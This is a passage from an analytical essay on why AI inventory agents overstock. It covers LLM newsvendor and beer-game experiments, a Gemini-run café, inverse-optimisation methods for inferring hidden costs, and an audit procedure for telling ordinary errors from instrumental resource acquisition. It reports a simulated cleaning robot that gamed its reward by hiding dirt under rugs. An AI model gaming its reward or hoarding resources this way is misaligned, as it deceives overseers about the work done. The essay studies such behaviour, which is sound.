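The agents at Alibaba, Amazon and JD.com learned to order by practising on past or simulated sales. A language model doesn't need this practice, because an engineer can tell it the costs and ask for an order. Researchers have given models the correct costs, and often the true distribution of demand, which removes the specification gap and most of the forecast gap. Many of the models still ordered far too much, and almost all of their surplus is residual. Instrumental acquisition would also appear in the residual, so it matters whether ordinary mistakes can explain the surplus.

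### How people order

The usual comparison is with an experiment on people, *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (2000), by Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon. Participants ordered an imaginary product that sold for 12 francs and was worthless if unsold. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300.

In the high-margin version a unit cost 3 francs, so a missed sale lost 9 francs and a leftover unit lost 3. The critical ratio was 0.75 and the best order was 225. In the low-margin version a unit cost 9 francs, which reversed the two losses and lowered the best order to 75. On average, people ordered 177 of the high-margin product and 134 of the low-margin one. Each figure lies between the best order for that product and average demand, which was about 150. A common explanation is that people start from average demand and adjust too little.

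Only a pull toward the middle produces a surplus of one product and a shortage of the other. Someone who exaggerated the harm of a stockout, or who liked having stock, would order too much of both products, while someone who hated leftovers would order too little of both.

### Language models as newsvendors

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. Each model ordered for 15 rounds, learning the demand and its profit after each one, and the researchers ran every condition 10 times. The last column below shows what the average low-margin order would earn per round in the long run, when the best order earns 114 francs:

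| | High-margin order (best 225) | Low-margin order (best 75) | Expected low-margin profit, francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 177 | 134 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | −60 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −24 |

GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many of the low-margin product, while people ordered 59 too many. All three models ordered so much that they lost money on average.

The models received the correct costs but barely used them. Tripling the purchase cost should have cut the order by 150 units, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o each cut it by 7, and LLaMA-8B raised it by 11. Taken alone, GPT-4's low-margin orders imply that it valued a missed sale at about four times the true loss, while its high-margin orders imply a value of about half the true loss.

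A pull toward average demand can't explain the whole surplus, because a model that ignored costs altogether would order about 150. The models' written reasons suggest that they also weighed the risks the wrong way round, stressing lost sales for the low-margin product and leftovers for the high-margin one. Sometimes a model worked out the best order and then moved away from it for the sake of "balance". Resource gathering is a poor explanation, since every model ordered at least 40 units too few of the high-margin product.

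Liu and colleagues also gave the models the newsvendor formula and moved demand to between 901 and 1,200, where no order in the range could lose money. GPT-4 then ordered about 5 units too many of the low-margin product, and GPT-4o ordered 1 too many. LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,000 units of each product, when the best orders were 1,125 for the high-margin product and 975 for the low-margin one, and it sometimes got the critical ratio wrong. The researchers conclude that the biases persist even with the formula and come from the models' architecture. That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-4o, which was almost exactly right. It fits GPT-4 better, because in the original demand range its low-margin orders drifted about 1.2 units further from the best level each round, even with the formula.

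*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models over 20 rounds of a similar problem and measured the pull towards average demand on a scale where 0 is the best order and 1 is average demand. For a high-margin product, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4, Qwen-2.5-72B about 0.7 and GPT-4o between 0.9 and 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 1.4, so it ordered less than average demand when it should have ordered more. A prompt that asked for more careful reflection lowered Qwen's score from 0.7 to about 0.26, which suggests that its orders didn't come from a fixed preference for stock.

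Demand chasing is the habit of ordering more after a busy round and less after a quiet one. Liu and colleagues found much more of it in models than in people. After the largest misses, GPT-4o moved its order toward the latest demand 83% to 100% of the time, while people did so 17% to 38% of the time. *AIM-Bench*, however, reports less chasing in models than in people.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured demand chasing differently. Liu and colleagues counted the direction of each change, however small, and people usually left their orders unchanged. *AIM-Bench* used the correlation between each order and the previous round's demand, which a string of tiny adjustments would barely affect. The two groups also tested mostly different models. Chasing mainly makes orders vary from round to round, and doesn't by itself explain why they would be too high on average.

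*AIM-Bench* also includes a task in which unsold goods carry over and delivery times vary. GPT-4.1 held 2.4 periods' worth of demand on average and ran out in 25% of periods. Qwen held 6.8 periods' worth and ran out just as often. GPT-4o held 4.6 and ran out in 46%. As in the Alibaba test, a heavy weight on availability can't fully explain why a model would hold more stock and still run out more often. DeepSeek-V3 understocked, holding 1.7 periods' worth and running out more than half the time.

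### Ordering the same goods again

Once deliveries take time, an agent can also overstock by ignoring goods that are already on their way. Suppose a shop sells 100 cartons a week, likes to end each week with 200, and waits three weeks for deliveries. Every week it orders 100 cartons plus whatever it is short of 200. In week 1 it happens to sell 160:

| Week | Delivered | Sold | Left at end of week | Ordered |
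|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 160 | 140 | 160 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 140 | 160 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 140 | 160 |
| 4 | 160 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 | 160 | 100 | 260 | 40 |
| 6 | 160 | 100 | 320 | 0 |

The shop is short of 60 cartons and orders them three times before the first 60 arrive, because it doesn't count goods already on order. For the same reason, it then cuts its orders for too long. If it keeps selling 100 cartons a week, the shelf is empty at the end of week 11 and holds 560 cartons by week 16. A shop that counted goods on order would buy the extra 60 once and be back at 200 cartons in week 4.

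John Sterman tested for this mistake in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), using the beer game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory pass orders up a chain and beer back down it. Each player sees only their own stock and their customer's orders. The test fits an equation to a player's decisions:

order = constant + x × stock on hand + y × goods on order + other terms

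Both x and y should be negative, since a player who has more needs to order less. A carton on order should reduce the next order as much as a carton in stock, because it will soon arrive, so y/x gives the share of goods on order that the player counts. Sterman's players cut their orders by 0.26 units for each extra unit in stock but by only about 0.09 for each extra unit on order, which means they counted 34% of the goods on order. Croson and Donohue (2006) later told players the exact distribution of customer demand, and the players still undercounted goods on order.

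In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the game with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The prompt gave the correct costs, 0.5 per period for a unit in stock and 1.0 for a backorder. They tried six line-ups from each model family, with and without sharing stock information along the chain, and ran each 32 times for 20 periods. In every condition the models gave goods on order less weight than stock on hand (p < 0.001). The researchers published p-values but not coefficients, so the size of this effect is unknown. Agents they trained on the same game by reinforcement learning also gave goods on order less weight.

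Stronger models generally lowered the total cost. Without shared information, replacing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 at all four companies cut it from 751 to 487, and replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 cut it from 642 to 567. But putting a single stronger model anywhere except at the retailer raised the total cost, because that model lowered its own company's costs at the others' expense.

### Panic orders and budget caps

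*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in the beer game sometimes reacted to a stockout with a very large order, which the supplier took for real demand. The researchers gave each agent a fixed budget that its orders couldn't exceed. Total costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which had ordered sensibly without a budget.

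A cap would restrain an agent equally well whether it was gathering resources or panic-ordering, so the savings alone don't show which it was doing. In the same study, changing the instruction from "minimize total costs" to minimizing a weighted average of backlog and holding costs reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The two goals are much the same, which suggests that the model had trouble interpreting the task.

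Over 30 runs of 25 weeks with the same settings, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927 and once reached 8,644. When the researchers asked Qwen-3 4B for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, its orders still varied as much from run to run. They attribute the errors to faulty ordering habits that the model repeats however often it is asked, including overreacting to backorders and neglecting goods on order. Even so, GPT-5 mini's total costs were 33% lower than those of student teams who had played the same game, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower.

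### Orders under a typhoon warning

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, November 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, which used much more recent models. In its 40-day game, a factory shipped through a port to an importer, who supplied a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, every company received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol each ran all four companies, on 10 sequences of customer demand. The prompt gave the correct costs, the demand distribution, and each company's stock and goods on order.

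A three-day closure costs the importer about 12 units of supply, so a simple response to a 50% warning is to raise the importer's stock target by 6. The researchers added this response to a base-stock rule and used it as a benchmark. The extra orders below cover the whole chain over days 11 to 15, when the update raised the risk:

| Who orders | Cost without a typhoon, compared with the base-stock rule | Extra units ordered after the warning | Change in average cost due to the warning | Share of goods on order counted |
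|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-stock rule with buffer | same | 14.0 | −2.0 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 12.5 | +17.0 | 69% to 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 25.7 | +26.3 | 47% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 46.8 | +61.9 | 52% to 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 33.1 | +169.4 | 27% or less |

The rise in cost for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet had higher costs on all 10 demand sequences. They also overstocked when there was no typhoon, which is the main reason their costs in calm weather were 44% and 77% higher, respectively, than those of the base-stock rule.

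Opus counted more of its goods on order than Sterman's players did, so neglect of those goods doesn't explain its reaction to the warning. Joo and colleagues suggest that ordering every day is part of the problem. Under the base-stock rule, a firm raises its target once and orders the difference once. The regression for Opus's importer implies that a 50% warning added about 2.4 units to its order each day, and the warning lasted for days. Opus's retailer and wholesaler also stocked up, although neither received goods directly through the port.

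Opus's extra orders were larger when the risk rose. On the day of the update, the chain ordered 9.5 units more than usual if the risk had risen and 1.6 more if it had fallen. When the port closed after a warning, Opus ordered less than it did in the same closure without one, which suggests it was not building stock for its own sake.

Sonnet's ordering is harder to explain. At the retailer and the factory it ordered more when more was already on its way, and its orders hardly fell when its stock was high. During the closure the chain ordered about 31 units more than it did without a warning. That pattern alone could come from carelessness or from a preference for holding stock, but Sonnet's chain didn't end up with a useful reserve. When the port closed after a raised warning, most of the chain's extra cost came from a shortage at the importer, because the wholesaler's orders had drained the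 importer's stock. Sonnet's retailer wrote on day 11 that it wanted "a small buffer". A model's stated reason doesn't prove what produced the order, but this one fits the size of the retailer's orders, about 5 extra units over five days.

Newer models seem to be steadier at this game. Jiang and colleagues used the same demand distribution, starting stock and delays, and the median variance of GPT-5's orders was 13.9, about twice the variance of customer demand. In calm weather, the orders of all four newer models varied less than customer demand at every company. The comparison is rough because the newer agents could see a record of past days and were told to minimize the whole chain's cost, while the older ones minimized their own. Joo and colleagues also ran the models at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have changed their orders.

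### The Stockholm café

The agents in the typhoon game could read the goods on order in every prompt. An agent that loses this record can overstock for a different reason, because it may order the same goods again. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks this is how the company's Stockholm café, which opened in April 2026, ended up with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) quotes Petersson as saying that the café's Gemini agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past" once an old order drops out of its memory.

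If Petersson is right, the order log should contain repeated purchases of ordinary size. Six orders of 1,000 napkins, weeks apart, would support the explanation, and one order of 6,000 would count against it.

The agent ordered the 120 eggs in the first week of stocking the café, when it had few past orders to forget, so forgetting doesn't explain the purchase. The café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, the agent suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. Andon Labs' own account, which Willison quotes, gives these details, and they look like ignorance of how a kitchen works.

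There is separate evidence that Andon Labs' agents forget things. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent that manages the company's shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. That policy was about staffing rather than purchasing, so the incident makes Petersson's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

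A badly chosen objective explains less of the overstocking. Andon Labs asked the agent to run the café profitably, and buying 6,000 napkins for a quiet café doesn't help with that. If the agent had only put too much weight on avoiding stockouts, it would have had too much bread every day, but on some days it missed the bakery's deadline.

Instrumental acquisition is an even worse explanation. Money would help with the widest range of later aims, but within weeks the agent had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up the café. It spent some of that money on eggs, coconut milk and bin bags, which are hard to use for anything else. Andon Labs also says that after a mistake the agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order, which an agent trying to hoard goods would be unlikely to do.

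One café is enough to show that the same agent can produce both a surplus and a shortage in a real business, but not how common either is. The best-known purchases are also a biased sample. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak told Zakavati, reporting for AFP, that ordering wasn't the agent's strong point, and that he had made a "wall of shame" to display its purchases. Such a display would leave out sensible orders.

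By November, running the model cost at least as much as the café's revenue on many days, according to Tuutti. Weak sales make any stockpile last longer, but they don't explain why the agent bought it. Andon Labs could easily test the memory explanation by including a running list of past orders and current stock in every prompt. If the repeat purchases stopped but the agent kept buying things the kitchen couldn't use, forgetting would explain the napkin purchases and poor judgement would explain the egg purchases.

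## Estimating a system's hidden costs from its orders

An auditor can't always see the costs a system acts on. Alibaba doesn't publish the weights in its live system, and the instructions AP described for the Stockholm café included no stockout penalty. But the orders are usually on record. The newsvendor rule calculates a stock level from costs, and an auditor can run it backwards to infer those costs.

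### Working backwards from 183 units

The method assumes that the decision-maker chooses the cheapest stock level under whatever costs it uses. Suppose an auditor sees a system restock the durable item to 183 units every week, and knows that weekly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30.

1. The stock is 83 units above mean demand, which is 2.77 standard deviations.
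2. Normal demand stays below that level about 99.7% of the time, so the critical ratio b/(b+h) is about 0.997.
3. Dividing 0.9972 by the remaining 0.0028 gives a b/h of about 350.

The true b/h for this item is about 138, so the system seems to give missed sales about two and a half times too much weight relative to storage. The estimate is sensitive to small differences in the stock level, because a large change in b/h moves the stock by only a few units. A stock level of 182 units would have implied a ratio of about 320, and 184 units a ratio of about 390.

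Even an exact ratio doesn't determine b or h. The system might charge 8 for a missed sale and 0.023 a week for storage, which leaves out most of the holding cost, or it might charge 20 and 0.058, which overprices missed sales.

The auditor also had to assume that the system's demand forecast was right. Other forecasts turn the same 183 units into very different costs:

| Demand the system plans for | Implied b/h | Implied penalty if h is 0.058 |
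|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 30 | 350 | 20 |
| Normal, mean 110, standard deviation 30 | 133 | 7.7 |
| Scarf's worst case, mean 100, standard deviation 30 | 33 | 1.9 |
| Power law with exponent 2, mean 100 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 60 | 11 | 0.6 |

A system with nearly correct costs and a forecast that is 10% too high holds the same stock as one with a perfect forecast and a stockout penalty of 20.

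### Chip-making machines and operating rooms

*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) applies this method to a firm that builds machines for making computer chips. Its customer, a large chip maker, announced orders months ahead but could postpone or cancel them for free. Of 143 announced orders, the customer cancelled 43 and changed the delivery date of another 76. The supplier had to decide when to start building each machine, since starting early risked a cancelled order or a finished machine sitting in storage, and starting late risked a late delivery.

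The researchers wrote a formula for the best starting date, with an unknown monthly cost for each of these three outcomes. They then looked for the costs that best explained when the supplier finished the 100 machines that went ahead. Because only the ratios matter, they fixed the cost of a month's delay at 1. The estimated cost was 3.03 for a month of storage and 2.11 for a month of work on an order that the customer later cancelled.

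A late machine can leave part of a chip factory idle, which costs far more than storage. But the customer bears most of that loss, so the estimates may describe the supplier's own incentives quite well. The estimates also assume that the supplier expected the actual cancellation rate of 30%. In the researchers' formula, a supplier that expected the customer to cancel half its orders would start on the same date if its cancellation cost were only 0.9. Such a belief is plausible, since Cohen and colleagues argue that the supplier distrusted the customer's forecasts. The published standard error on the storage cost, only 0.013, doesn't account for uncertainty about what the supplier believed.

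*Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) shows how much beliefs can matter. It examines 258 heart operations for which hospital staff had to reserve operating-room time in advance. Reserving too much left the room idle, and reserving too little made the schedule overrun. On average, staff reserved 338 minutes and operations took 367.

About 63% of the operations ran past their reserved time. By the newsvendor rule, that share alone implies that the hospital treated an idle minute as 0.63/0.37, or about 1.7, times as costly as a minute of overrun. The full method predicts the length of each operation from the patient, the surgeon and the procedure, then finds the cost ratio that fits each reservation. The median ratio was 1.8 or 1.6, depending on how the researchers explained the remaining variation.

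This was surprising, because earlier research had estimated that overruns cost 75% more than idle time. When Olivares and colleagues assumed, based on studies of other hospitals, that this hospital's forecasts were 20% too short, the ratio fell to about 0.5. The same reservations could mean that the hospital cared more about idle rooms or more about overruns, depending on the assumed forecast error.

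They also took the 75% figure as given and solved for the forecast error. The forecasts came out about 15% too short on average, but almost unbiased for emergencies. Surgeons may understate the length of routine operations to fit them into the schedule, whereas emergency patients get a place anyway. This difference makes the forecasting explanation more convincing, although the reservations alone can't confirm it.

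### Why different rewards can produce the same orders

Two broader methods infer objectives from decisions. Inverse optimisation searches for an objective that makes the observed decisions optimal under known constraints. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that explains a sequence of actions, where each action affects the situation, or state, in which the agent takes the next one.

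Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the second method with a similar one from economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both methods assume that people or agents maximise an expected reward, and in both, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Any of those rewards will do for some purposes. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and it improved route quality by 16% to 24%. An auditor has a harder task, because predicting what an agent will do in changed conditions can require the specific reward it faces (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

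Some of the ambiguity is trivial. A reward that pays the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, and multiplying a reward by ten changes nothing, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. A subtler kind comes from moving rewards through time. Take the cash reward that Amazon used in 2022, with the durable item's prices and a weekly discount factor g of 0.9981:

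20 × units sold − 12 × units ordered

Now charge the agent 12 for each unit in stock at the start of the week, and credit it 12g for each unit left at the end. Next week's charge cancels this week's credit, so the best orders stay the same. The new reward simplifies to

8 × units sold − 0.023 × units left over

The two rewards lead to the same orders, even though only the second has a storage charge. Using 15 instead of 12 gives a reward that adds about 3 for every unit the agent has left on Sunday and subtracts 3 again on Monday. Someone who saw only the Sunday bonus might think the designers wanted a stockpile.

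Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how far this ambiguity goes. They assume that the agent's choices are slightly random, so that it usually picks the best action but sometimes picks others, and picks costly mistakes less often. The frequency of each action then reveals more than a single fixed choice would. Even so, any reward of this form fits the behaviour:

reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − g × (expected v of the next state)

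Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ measures how random the choices are. The function v gives the total future reward from each state, and the observer can give it any values. If a warehouse can start the week with 0 to 300 units and order 0 to 300 more, the reward consists of 90,601 numbers, one for each combination of stock and order. An observer who knows the agent's behaviour perfectly can still choose 301 of them freely, one for each stock level.

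Cao and colleagues explain that the difficulty is separating immediate rewards from future ones. This matters for any claim that a system acquires stock as a means to something else, because an agent rewarded for having stock can place the same orders as one rewarded later for what the stock makes possible.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates this limit, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for much more general states and actions. The latter also states that behaviour doesn't constrain the reward in situations that never arise. If a warehouse has never held more than 200 units, we can't infer from its orders how its system values the 500th. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a fixed rule to choose one of the equivalent rewards and bounds the error in estimating it. This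 makes the estimate precise but doesn't show that the agent uses that reward.

*IR³* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models to detect when a model exploits flaws in its reward. Its reward estimates can also be off by an unknown constant, which can differ for each prompt, so they give the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts.

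More varied evidence can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching agents with the same reward act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether a set of environments is different enough. It also covers rewards made up of a few known terms with unknown weights. The newsvendor calculation assumes a reward of this kind, so it leaves only the scale of b and h undetermined instead of 301 numbers, but it also rules out any aim that the chosen terms don't include.

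### Adding a prior guess about the costs

Another way to choose among the possible rewards is to start from a guess. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, look for the costs that minimise

α × (squared distance from the guess) + (extra cost of the observed orders compared with the best orders)

The second term uses the estimated costs. A higher α gives the guess more weight relative to the orders. The formula also allows for mistakes in the orders. Strict inverse optimisation accepts only costs that make the observed orders exactly optimal, so it may find none if the decision-maker is careless.

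They tested the method on a simulated shop with room for 15 units and average demand of 10. The demonstrator, a simulated manager whose orders the method observes, acted on a holding cost of 8 when the true value was 0.5, and so kept too little stock. With α at 0.1, the results were:

| | Cost per unit ordered | Holding cost | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values the demonstrator acted on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
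| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Estimate | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The estimated holding cost, 2.3, is close to the guess and far from 8. That suited Junca and Leiva, who wanted to learn a good ordering policy from a flawed demonstrator. Their policy restocked to 14 units, as the best policy did, except when the shelves were already nearly full.

An auditor would want to recover the 8, because that error explains the orders. When the researchers used the true costs as the guess and raised α, the estimates moved towards the true costs even though the demonstrator was still acting on the wrong ones. An auditor who did the same with an overstocking system could conclude that it was using the right costs.

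### What production plans at Dow implied

In the newest industrial study, *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analysed 70 production plans for a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products. They assumed that the planners were minimising a weighted sum of seven terms: the holding cost, four penalties for stock above or below a desired range at the start or end of a production run, and two terms for irregular production cycles and idle time. They estimated the weights from 50 plans and tested them on the other 20, repeating this with five random splits. They had no true costs to compare the estimates with, so they asked a planner instead.

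The estimate gave holding cost a weight of zero and penalised stock below the desired range much more heavily than stock above it. An expert planner explained that the planners never calculate holding costs and control stock by keeping it within the ranges, so the upper limits partly serve to discourage excess stock, as a holding cost would. Without that explanation, the weights would suggest that the planners stockpile. The estimation method also favours solutions with few non-zero weights, which may have helped to push the holding-cost weight to zero.

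Dixit and colleagues drew 11 conclusions from the weights, and the planner confirmed nine. This is encouraging, although a Dow planner had also helped draw up the list of possible objectives. One rejected conclusion was that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. The planner accepted the opposite conclusion, which came from a version of the model with weights that changed over time.

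The other rejected conclusion was that planners weigh idle time against stock levels. The planner said they almost never idle the plant on purpose. The plans contained a few short gaps, perhaps for outside reasons, but the method treated them as choices and lowered its estimate of the penalty on idle time to fit. The researchers also warn that a high estimated shortage penalty for a particular product might mean that the company regularly underestimates demand for that product.

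### Changes that separate costs from forecasts

An auditor can learn more by comparing products or changing the conditions. Each of these four errors, on its own, leads to 183 units of the durable item, but they have different effects elsewhere:

| Error | Short-lived item | Durable item with an extra storage fee of 0.50 a week | Durable item with steadier demand (standard deviation 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
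| Storage charged at 0.023 for every item | 183 | 146 | 128 |
| Missed sales charged at 20 | 140 | 158 | 128 |
| Average demand forecast 10% too high | 135 | 155 | 134 |
| Standard deviation forecast 13% too high | 129 | 151 | 128 |

Items with different shelf lives are the most useful to compare, because their true holding costs differ so much. If a system holds 183 units of both a short-lived item and a long-lived one, it is probably leaving out the cost of goods losing value. Comparing items with steadier demand helps reveal a forecast that is too high on average, because safety stock shrinks with the standard deviation while the extra ten units in the forecast remain. Olivares and colleagues note that differences in uncertainty could have helped them separate the effects of costs and forecasts at the hospital, but they found no significant differences between the operations.

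If the auditor knows which demand distribution the system is using, a storage fee can reveal b and h themselves. Suppose the fee of 0.50 lowers the stock from 183 to 146. The implied ratio falls from 350 to 15, so

b/h = 350 and b/(h + 0.50) = 15

Solving these gives an h of about 0.022 and a b of about 7.8, close to the 0.023 and 8 the system uses. A simulation can supply the known demand, as long as the system uses the distribution it receives.

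An auditor who doesn't know the forecast can still find b/h by adding a small storage fee, then raising the penalty for missed sales until the stock returns to its old level. If the forecast hasn't changed, b/h must also be back at its old value, so the rise in the penalty divided by the fee equals b/h. With a fee of 0.01, the penalty has to rise by 3.50 if b/h is 350, and by 0.11 if b/h is 11.

Raising the selling price instead would be less reliable because, as Olivares and colleagues point out, a price change affects both demand and the cost of running out. The system also has to respond to the new costs. The agent that Maggiar and colleagues trained takes each product's costs as inputs, so it should adjust at once, but an agent trained on one fixed set of costs would need retraining first.

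Real data will be messier than the table. Some of the predicted stock levels differ by only three or four units, and a system can have several errors at once.

### Why almost any stockpile implies a cost

The main weakness of these methods is that they assume the orders are optimal, or close to it. They will therefore assign a cost to almost any stockpile, even one with an entirely different cause. Suppose a software fault duplicates an order and leaves 300 units of the durable item. With the correct demand distribution, the implied penalty is the absurd four billion per missed sale already calculated for that level, so an auditor would look for another explanation. If the auditor instead assumes that the system plans for power-law demand, the same 300 units imply a b/h of 35 and a penalty of about 2 per missed sale, which looks ordinary.

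Slightly imperfect training can distort the estimate just as badly. When the holding cost includes only the cost of capital, an agent that holds 300 units instead of the optimal 183 still comes within 0.3% of the maximum profit, but its orders imply a penalty for missed sales 200 million times higher than the actual one.

An auditor can test the assumption with data on several products. GPT-4, for example, seemed to overvalue missed sales of one newsvendor product and undervalue those of the other, so no single misjudgement of their cost explains both. But if the auditor lets the assumed forecast vary freely between products, some combination of costs and forecasts will usually fit the orders.

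Stock that a system holds for some other purpose would also look like an ordinary cost error. Suppose a system has the right costs for the durable item, but its learned objective also rewards it 0.035 a week for each unit in the building. Its net holding cost is then 0.023, and it holds 183 units, as it would if an engineer had counted only the cost of capital. The two cases can't be distinguished from orders for this item, even if demand is known and however many storage fees are tried, because the net holding cost is the same in both.

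## Testing the ordinary explanations before inferring acquisition

An auditor inside the company can read the reward code and the accounts as well as the order ledger. They can also change the reward, run the system again and check whether the stock changes as calculated.

### The steps of the test

The sequence matters, because costs are easy to adjust once an auditor knows how much stock they have to explain.

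1. Before seeing the stock count, work out the true costs and the demand distribution from invoices, write-offs and sales records, and write them down as ranges.
2. Read the written reward, including the parts that affect stock without looking like costs, such as the discount factor, the value of leftover stock and any service-level target.
3. Calculate the best stock under true costs (A), under the written reward (B) and under the written reward with the system's own forecasts (C). Then count the actual stock (D).
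4. Check the ledger for duplicated orders, the open orders for goods the system has lost track of, and the agent for signs of poor training.
5. Write down the stock level that corrected costs should produce. Then correct them, retrain the agent (or re-solve the problem, if an optimiser calculates the orders) and compare.

The ranges can be useful even if they are wide. If the records show only that storing the short-lived item costs between 1 and 4 a week, A is still between 113 and 137 units.

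The auditor should retrain the agent twice, once with the corrected cost and once with the old one, because retraining alone might reduce stock. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows how hard a result is to interpret when several things change at once. Osei trained a simulated cleaning robot on a reward that counted the squares a cheap sensor read as clean. The robot hid two patches of dirt under rugs and delivered none to the bin. After Osei added a penalty for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it, the retrained robot hid none and delivered two of the four patches.

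But the second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the software accidentally overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's performance fell back towards the original's, so the penalty alone may not have been enough.

Retraining also replaces the network under investigation. If the stock falls, the wrong cost was enough to produce the surplus, but something else might still have caused the old network to hold it. If the agent takes costs as inputs, the auditor can avoid this problem by changing the input and keeping the network. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes similar investigations of language models and calls careful changes to the prompt or environment by far the most effective way to check an explanation. It also warns that it can be hard to tell what a change has altered.

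### A surplus of 70 units and a surplus of 275

Suppose two warehouses use the same ordering system for the short-lived item. An engineer counted only the cost of capital, so the storage cost in the reward is 0.023 a week when the true cost is 2.00. The system also forecasts average demand of 110 when the true average is 100. One warehouse holds 195 units and the other holds 400.

| | Warehouse with 195 units | Warehouse with 400 units |
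|---|---|---|
| A: true costs, correct demand | 125 | 125 |
| B: written reward, correct demand | 183 | 183 |
| C: written reward, system's forecast | 193 | 193 |
| D: actual stock | 195 | 400 |
| Specification gap | 58 | 58 |
| Forecast gap | 10 | 10 |
| Residual | 2 | 207 |

In the warehouse with 195 units, the wrong cost and the wrong forecast account for 68 of the 70 surplus units. Correcting the cost should lower the target from 193 to 135, and correcting the forecast as well should lower it to 125. The warehouse sells about 100 units a week, so the change should be visible within about a week.

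If the wrong holding cost fully explains the overstocking, an agent retrained with the corrected cost should aim for about 135 units. To come within half a percent of the best reward, it has to aim within about 9 units of that number. If it settles at 165, the wrong holding cost wasn't the whole explanation.

In the warehouse with 400 units, the same two errors leave 207 units unexplained. A normal weekly order is about 100 units, so if an order for 103 or 104 were placed three times by mistake, the two extra orders would produce almost exactly this surplus. The repeated orders would appear in the ledger. A system that orders nothing while it is above its target would then start the next two weeks with about 300 and 200 units and be back at 193 the week after. If the warehouse still has 400 units a month later, the system is rebuilding the surplus, so a one-off mistake can't be the cause.

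Poor training could produce a lasting surplus, because at this storage charge, holding 400 units instead of 193 lowers the agent's reward by only a little over half a percent. The auditor can check for poor training by starting the simulator with 400 units in stock. A well-trained agent should then order nothing.

Correcting the holding cost would probably remove this surplus too. With storage at 2.00 a week, holding 400 units would take more than two-thirds of the item's profit, and even poor training should produce a better stock level than that. A fall in stock after the correction could therefore mean either that the cost was wrong or that the training was poor. The auditor needs the calculated value of C to tell which.

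### One behaviour with two causes

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, demonstrates the same problem on a grid of 25 squares. In Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the long-run reward for each action in each situation. Jueng's agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal eight steps away. Falling into a pit, which can happen after four steps, ends the run and gives a reward of −10. A step that reaches neither gives −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95 per step.

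Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to 5 in one experiment and to 20 in another. The agent headed for a pit in all ten runs of both. To see whether it should have, compare the discounted value of each route from the start:

goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.60 = 6.38

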